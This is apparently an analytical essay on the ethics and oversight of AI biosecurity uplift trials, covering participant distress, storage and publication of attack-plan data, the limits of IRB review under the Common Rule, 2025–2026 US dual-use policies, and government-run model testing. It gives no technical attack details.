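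Gupta and colleagues do not mention an ethics review, informed consent, screening for harmful intent, or a debriefing, so readers can't tell whether the trial included any of them. Hong and colleagues reported their own review and consent in only a few sentences. Reporting these safeguards matters more in a trial that asks students to plan mass murder than in a study of laboratory technique.

Much of what the participants received came from the researchers, who gave everyone, including the people without the model, an agent, a target, a budget and a sample of a completed plan. Choosing an agent and a target is part of an attacker's work, and a public chatbot with working safeguards should not supply a finished example. By the counterfactual test, these materials may have added more than the model did, at least for biology, where the trial found no material uplift.

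The plans were mostly poor. Technical experts gave the biological plans written or revised with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing casualties on the intended scale, although experts in security and terrorism put it at nearly 20%. So participants probably did not leave with a workable plan. But the researchers learned this only from the trial, so they could not have relied on it when they designed the safeguards.

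The archive is a larger worry than any one participant's memory. Because one group wrote two versions, the trial produced roughly 700 plans, as well as 6,829 conversations with the model. At least four experts rated each plan. The plans are student work and most are wrong, but a thief who also had the ratings could sort them by quality. Gupta and colleagues told the graders to account for missing or inaccurate steps in their scores but not to identify them. The aim may have been to save time, but the instruction also limits the damage from a theft because it kept expert corrections out of the files. The paper describes no security for the files comparable to RAND's protected network.

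Gupta and colleagues handled one part of publication well, because readers learned about a weakness only after Amazon had reduced it. They found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and they reported that Amazon then retrained the model, updated its filters and repeated the test before wider release. But the paper also names the agent in every scenario, and readers don't need those names to understand the method.

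### Distress and suspicion

Participants in Amazon's trial read roughly one page about the attacker's life, motives and radicalisation, then wrote in the first person and future tense ("I will acquire...") for six hours. Those who returned for the second day did four more hours. This exercise fits Bostrom's term "evocation hazard", the risk that a vivid presentation will trigger harmful states of mind that a dry account of the same facts would not.

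Most students would probably find such a day unpleasant and then forget it, but someone who has survived an attack or already has violent thoughts might not forget it. Gupta and colleagues report no measure of distress. Hong and colleagues surveyed frustration and effort, but those questions measure workload rather than distress.

The persona was meant to make participants think more like real attackers, whom researchers cannot recruit. Paskov and colleagues heard in their interviews that the value of a result depends partly on how well the framing of the task approximates an attacker's behaviour. But the graders scored accuracy, completeness and the chance of success, and participants can attempt all of these without imagining that they hate the victims. OpenAI's participants answered technical questions instead of adopting a persona. Researchers should test whether a persona changes the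 scores before using one again.

A participant may also come under suspicion later. Bostrom described a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having certain information makes someone a target or an object of dislike. If an employer or border official found a first-person plan for a massacre with a student's name on it and didn't know its context, the student would have trouble explaining it. Researchers can store names separately from plans and give each participant a letter confirming what the study was. Active Site used coded identifiers and pseudonyms mainly to keep assessors from knowing who had used AI, but these measures would also protect participants.

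When a study leaves participants with false beliefs, researchers usually correct those beliefs in a debriefing at the end. In a bioweapon-uplift trial, correcting participants' technical mistakes would amount to giving expert feedback on an attack plan. The debriefing can cover distress, confidentiality and whom to contact, but it has to leave those mistakes uncorrected.

### How much to publish

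Biosecurity experts disagree about how much to disclose. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, specialists' advice on information hazards ranged from sharing more widely to disclosing only when absolutely necessary. Several experts debated the question under their own names at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). They were discussing computer models and biological data, but anyone who has run an uplift trial faces the same choices.

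Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted openness to be the default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. A US National Academies committee took a similar view in 1982, concluding that open scientific achievement gave better security than secrecy, even where nuclear weapons were concerned. Jaime Yassif, then at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, preferred tiered access, with low-risk tools open to all and stricter conditions for riskier ones. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers have since endorsed a similar approach to certain infectious-disease data. The article noted that nobody can recall such data once they are online, which is also true of a leaked chat log.

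James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience helped to write a report on weaknesses in the systems that screen DNA orders. He said the reviewers' opinions depended on their own tolerance for risk, and the most cautious had an outsized influence because authors tend to remove material until everyone is satisfied. He wanted formal norms for what counts as a significant hazard, rather than experts deciding case by case. Nicholas Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale said his company's reviewers agreed fairly easily after it asked them to concentrate on concrete and immediate risks.

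Withholding information has drawbacks even when the motive is good. Lewis and colleagues described scientists who reported a new type of bacterial toxin in 2013 and said that existing antitoxins did not work against it. The scientists withheld the genetic sequence for safety, which made their alarming claim harder to check. When other laboratories obtained samples of the bacteria, their results contradicted the earlier findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

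SecureBio and RAND researchers who reanalysed Active Site's trial revised the count of participants who had chosen the right materials. They needed the participants' chats and notebooks to do this. Some other trials are harder to check, because three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were unlikely ever to be made public, for security or commercial reasons.

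One of those interviewees proposed advisory boards and tiered access, so that trusted readers would see more than the public does. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggested that government AI security institutes keep a restricted register, where researchers would file their methods for independent review before collecting data. Auditors could then check whether a team had changed its tests after seeing the results, without the sensitive protocol becoming public. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested at the workshop that potentially risky experiments could take place in government facilities under strict controls. This would suit trials in which trained biologists use models with their safeguards turned off.

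When access is restricted, somebody has to choose the trusted readers, and the people chosen may all think alike. Much of the useful criticism of the early trials came from outsiders. Gary Marcus could question OpenAI's statistics, and 1a3orn could point out that the MIT exercise had no control group, only because the relevant facts were public.

But those facts were not hazardous. A team can publish its sample size, time limits, scoring rules, average scores and vetting procedures, and say whether the model's safeguards were on, without helping an attacker much. It can reserve the plans, chat logs and exact tasks for auditors. Deciding whether to publish results for each stage of an attack is harder because they help both defenders and attackers, and independent reviewers are most useful for that decision.

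These questions are best settled before recruitment. Lewis and colleagues warned that a late attempt to suppress information can publicise it. Early agreement also makes it harder for a company that has seen an embarrassing result to start citing security as a reason not to publish it.

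## Who reviews these trials and what the rules leave out

The fourth premise of the case for trials is that someone independent checks that the added danger is small. When researchers report independent approval, they usually mean approval from an institutional review board (IRB). IRBs protect participants, not the people outside the trial who have the most to lose if it is run badly.

### What an ethics board weighs

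American IRBs follow federal regulations called the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services reproduces in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. Before it approves a study, it must find that the researchers have kept the risks to participants low, will choose them fairly, will get their informed consent and will protect their privacy. It must also find the remaining risks reasonable, given any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. In an uplift trial, these risks include laboratory injuries, distress, and the chance that someone connects a participant's name with an attack plan. The board may invite a biosecurity specialist to advise it, but the specialist cannot vote.

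The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. A company that runs a trial with its own money usually doesn't need review by an institutional review board (IRB), unless state law or a partner university's policy requires it. The rule defines research as work designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a company could also argue that a trial testing one model to decide on one release isn't research by that definition.

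The rule does not cover all federal work either. It exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with consenting adults if they are brief, harmless and unlikely to have lasting effects, and if the researchers keep the answers anonymous or meet one of two similar conditions. Solving puzzles is one of the rule's examples. A researcher could plausibly put an afternoon of written biology questions in this category, but not Amazon's trial, which involved ten hours of planning a massacre in the first person. The rule also excludes authorised operational activities in support of national security, so a defence or intelligence agency might be able to run a trial without board review.

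The most important limit is in section 46.111(a)(2) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It tells boards not to count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they are responsible for. According to PRIMR's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, the Food and Drug Administration's regulations contain the same instruction. (PRIMR is an American association for people who work in research ethics.)

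The clause has a good purpose. It keeps a board from blocking a study because its members dislike the policies that the findings might support. One commenter on a second PRIMR post recalled a meeting where it became clear that some IRB staff would consider research harmful if it could support gun control. But in an uplift trial, the clause also keeps the board from weighing one of the main dangers, that an attacker will read the published results and learn where to look for help.

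It is less clear whether the clause covers a participant who misuses what they learned, or a thief who steals the plans a month later. Neither is obviously a long-range effect, and "knowledge gained in the research" normally means the study's findings. But the rest of the provision requires the board to weigh only "risks to subjects", so even if Congress or HHS deleted the long-range clause, boards would still have no duty to weigh the danger to everyone else.

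SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, concluded in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that most boards would take the clause to rule out protection against harms to groups. The committee added that the regulations let boards count benefits to society as a whole but not harms to it.

Boards may have more freedom than this suggests. The same commenter argued that a board can consider bad consequences when it judges the importance of the knowledge, and that in some cases this importance is negative. HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* says that boards commonly consider risks to people outside a study, although the regulations barely address them. So a board could probably find grounds to refuse a reckless uplift trial. But this safeguard is weak, since knowledge can be important because it is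 dangerous, and the wording therefore does not clearly support a refusal. A board can also follow the rules without ever considering risks to people outside the study, and few boards have a member who could assess them.

### The dual-use rules in late 2026

Rules on dual-use research deal with misuse directly, and the United States has rewritten them twice since 2024. In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy requiring institutions with federal funding to review certain experiments on listed pathogens and toxins. On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful) and called for a new policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory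 Biosafety* notes that the order also called for a strategy on research without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research with a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as an agent that spreads more easily, and the results could seriously harm society. If a project might fall under the ban, the researcher and an institutional committee assess its risks and benefits. A single independent federal body then reviews it, within 90 days where practicable. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Federal agencies and institutions have until January 2027 to put much of the policy in place. Until then, potentially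 dangerous projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has paused will stay paused, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

The new policy has no list of organisms. Any microorganism or toxin that can cause harm may count as a biological agent, but the work has to involve one. Purely computational research, even if it designs new agents, is not prohibited unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

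Federal oversight only partly covers privately funded work. An institution that receives federal life-science money must check all its life-science research, including privately funded projects, and report potentially dangerous projects every year. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though not doing so may count against them if they later seek federal funding or contracts.

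The drafters' definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, and they tell researchers to consider "informational" risks. However, these risks count only when they arise from work with a biological agent, and a planning trial involves none.

### Two invented trials

Suppose an AI company with no federal research money pays 200 biology students to spend two days writing attack plans with a model that has its safeguards turned off. Suppose also that a university uses an NIH grant to test whether 60 novices can carry out basic genetic engineering on a harmless bacterium, with half of them using a chatbot.

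| Rule | Company's planning trial | University's laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Requires no IRB | IRB checks for harm to participants |
| 2026 dual-use policy | Does not apply | University checks for dangerous research and finds none |
| NIH biosafety rules | Do not apply | Biosafety committee checks for accidents and escapes |
| DNA-screening policy | Does not apply | University buys synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers |

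The biosafety row reflects NIH's current guidelines on engineered genetic material, which bind the institutions NIH supports. A draft replacement, summarised by NIH (2026), would extend them to natural pathogens and toxins but would still address accidents and containment. The last row refers to a White House policy of November 5, 2026, which Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes. It requires everyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that check customers and the sequences they order. Like the NIH guidelines, the policy applies only to recipients of federal support, and Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap.

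No rule requires a review of the company's trial, the more dangerous of the two. If the company won a federal grant, the trial would probably need IRB review, but the dual-use policy still wouldn't apply because the students handle no biological agent. Several people review the university's trial, but none of them has to consider what the 60 novices will be able to do when they leave.

### Should dual-use review cover uplift trials?

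The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) suggested that Congress extend dual-use oversight to computational research and the private sector. It was mainly worried about AI models that could help create pandemic pathogens. A law written for those models might not cover a planning trial, in which a student writes ordinary prose with a chatbot's help, so Congress would have to mention uplift trials explicitly.

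There is a strong case for having the new federal review body review these trials. A federally funded biologist may need its approval to modify a virus in one laboratory, but nobody needs its approval to recruit 500 strangers and have them plan an attack. The body is also supposed to include experts in biosecurity, law enforcement and ethics, who are much better placed than an institutional review board to judge how a trial might go wrong.

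One objection is that review would delay trials. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November 2026, so a 90-day review, on top of the institution's own assessment, could easily last longer than a model stays current. The policy allows a 30-day review only for public emergencies and projects critical to national security. A better solution is to approve the protocol once and let researchers reuse it with later models. They would need another review only if they changed the tasks or participants, or if a new model was much more capable than the one the reviewers had in mind. Most of the delay would then fall on the first trial.

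The objection that dual-use rules are built around lists of organisms applies to the 2024 policy but not to its replacement. Lists are still useful because people can apply them without much argument. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) found that biosafety staff considered even the 2024 policy unclear and hard to use, and a general test of risk leaves more to judgement. For uplift trials, a list of design features would work better than a list of organisms or a general test. Review could be compulsory if the model has no safeguards, participants write a complete plan, or experts correct participants' mistakes.

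The most serious objection is that companies would respond by using their own employees and publishing nothing. A rule that applied only to published trials would encourage this, so the rule would have to cover unpublished trials too, and the government would need a way to learn about them. The usual penalty, loss of research grants, would also do little to deter a company that has none. The threat of losing federal contracts may matter more, since AI companies sell to the government.

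A middle option is a hazard board, separate from the IRB, that looks only at danger to people outside the trial. Its members would need expertise in biosecurity, information security and experimental design, and could not have financial ties to the company whose model is being tested. The board could review a protocol in two or three weeks, demand changes or reject it, and publish a short account of its decision without the sensitive details.

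Parts of such a review system already exist. Active Site's advisory board assessed what was safe to publish, though two of its members represented funders. In PRIMR's second post, Elisa Hurley, then its executive director, described a Stanford University programme that requires researchers to address the possible social harms of their AI projects before they receive funding. In the U.S. Congress, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, which could serve as a public review body for uplift trials if lawmakers gave it authority over them. A Senate committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025.

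A voluntary board would depend on others to enforce its decisions. Funders could withhold money until the board approved a protocol, and AI developers could require its approval before giving outside researchers models with the safeguards turned off. These conditions would cover most independent trials of closed models, but they would not cover a developer's own trials, such as Anthropic's, unless the developer promised in its published safety policy to submit them. Because the field is small, board members would also often be reviewing their colleagues' work.

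### Governments as testers

Governments can run trials themselves, with the advantages of secure buildings, vetted staff and no model to sell. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 AI systems since November 2023, has produced one of the clearest findings of uplift so far. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used leading models to write laboratory protocols for a virology task had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

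This figure is a ratio of odds, so how much more likely people were to succeed with AI depends on how many succeeded without it. If 10% of the internet-only group wrote a feasible protocol, the ratio implies that about 34% of the AI group did, which is a little over three times the share, not almost five. If 30% of the internet-only group did, it implies about 67% with AI, or just over twice the share. The institute does not report what share of each group succeeded.

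The institute also does not give the number of participants alongside the result. If its interval is an ordinary 95% interval from a simple comparison of two groups, the study must have included at least about 260 protocols, which would make it considerably larger than OpenAI's. But 260 people writing one protocol each would be much stronger evidence than 65 people writing four each, and readers cannot tell how many people took part or how long they had. The institute does explain how it scores protocols that models write by themselves. It uses a 10-point scale, treats anything below 5 as infeasible, and has confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols work.

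The institute sensibly withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but it should publish the number of participants and their success rates. It has also studied how AI use affects success in hands-on work and says it hopes to release more of those results.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, by contrast, published almost everything about its tiny trial. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten of the laboratory's employees, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Their task was a common three-day procedure that makes harmless bacteria produce a protein.

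Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. A chemical test confirmed the protein for three of those with the model and two of those without it. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap between the groups.

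The observations are more useful than the scores. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Some participants who used o1 said its answers were so long that they slowed the work. From such cases, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead describe in detail how people use the models. But a developer that wants to loosen its safeguards still needs an estimate of the effect's size, and the researchers' other proposal fits that need better. They suggested running a few large trials, perhaps through a consortium, finding out where the models help, and building benchmarks around those points to test later models.

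Los Alamos obtained approval from its own human-subjects board. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended formal review even for trials that don't legally need it, because it makes the research more legitimate. They also wanted tasks to stay harmless despite any mistake a beginner might plausibly make. Using employees also made the trial safer, since a national laboratory knows a lot about its staff. But employees are used to technical instructions and may do better than an ordinary novice, with or without AI.

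The American counterpart to the UK institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, including biological ones. CAISI has little power to make developers cooperate. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had passed no law creating broad regulatory powers over AI.

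The service describes three relevant Senate bills from the current Congress. S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and has provisions against using AI to develop chemical, biological and other threats. S. 4069 would set standards for preparing biological data for AI models, and S. 4363 concerns the government's next assessment of biological threats. Common standards could make different companies' trials easier to compare. But as the service describes them, none of the bills would require anyone to review the danger of a trial before it starts. All three will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

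Government trials still depend on AI companies. OpenAI gave Los Alamos access to its models and technical help, and a tester that relies on a company's voluntary help may hesitate to publish results that would embarrass that company. A legal right to test models before release, with their safeguards off, would remove much of that pressure.

Researchers can keep plans and chat logs inside a secure government site, but the national security exclusion in the Common Rule could leave their trial with less outside review than a university trial would get. Other countries might also suspect that a secret programme of planning biological attacks was not purely defensive. A hazard board with security clearance could examine the full protocol and publish the number of participants, the safeguards and the main results.
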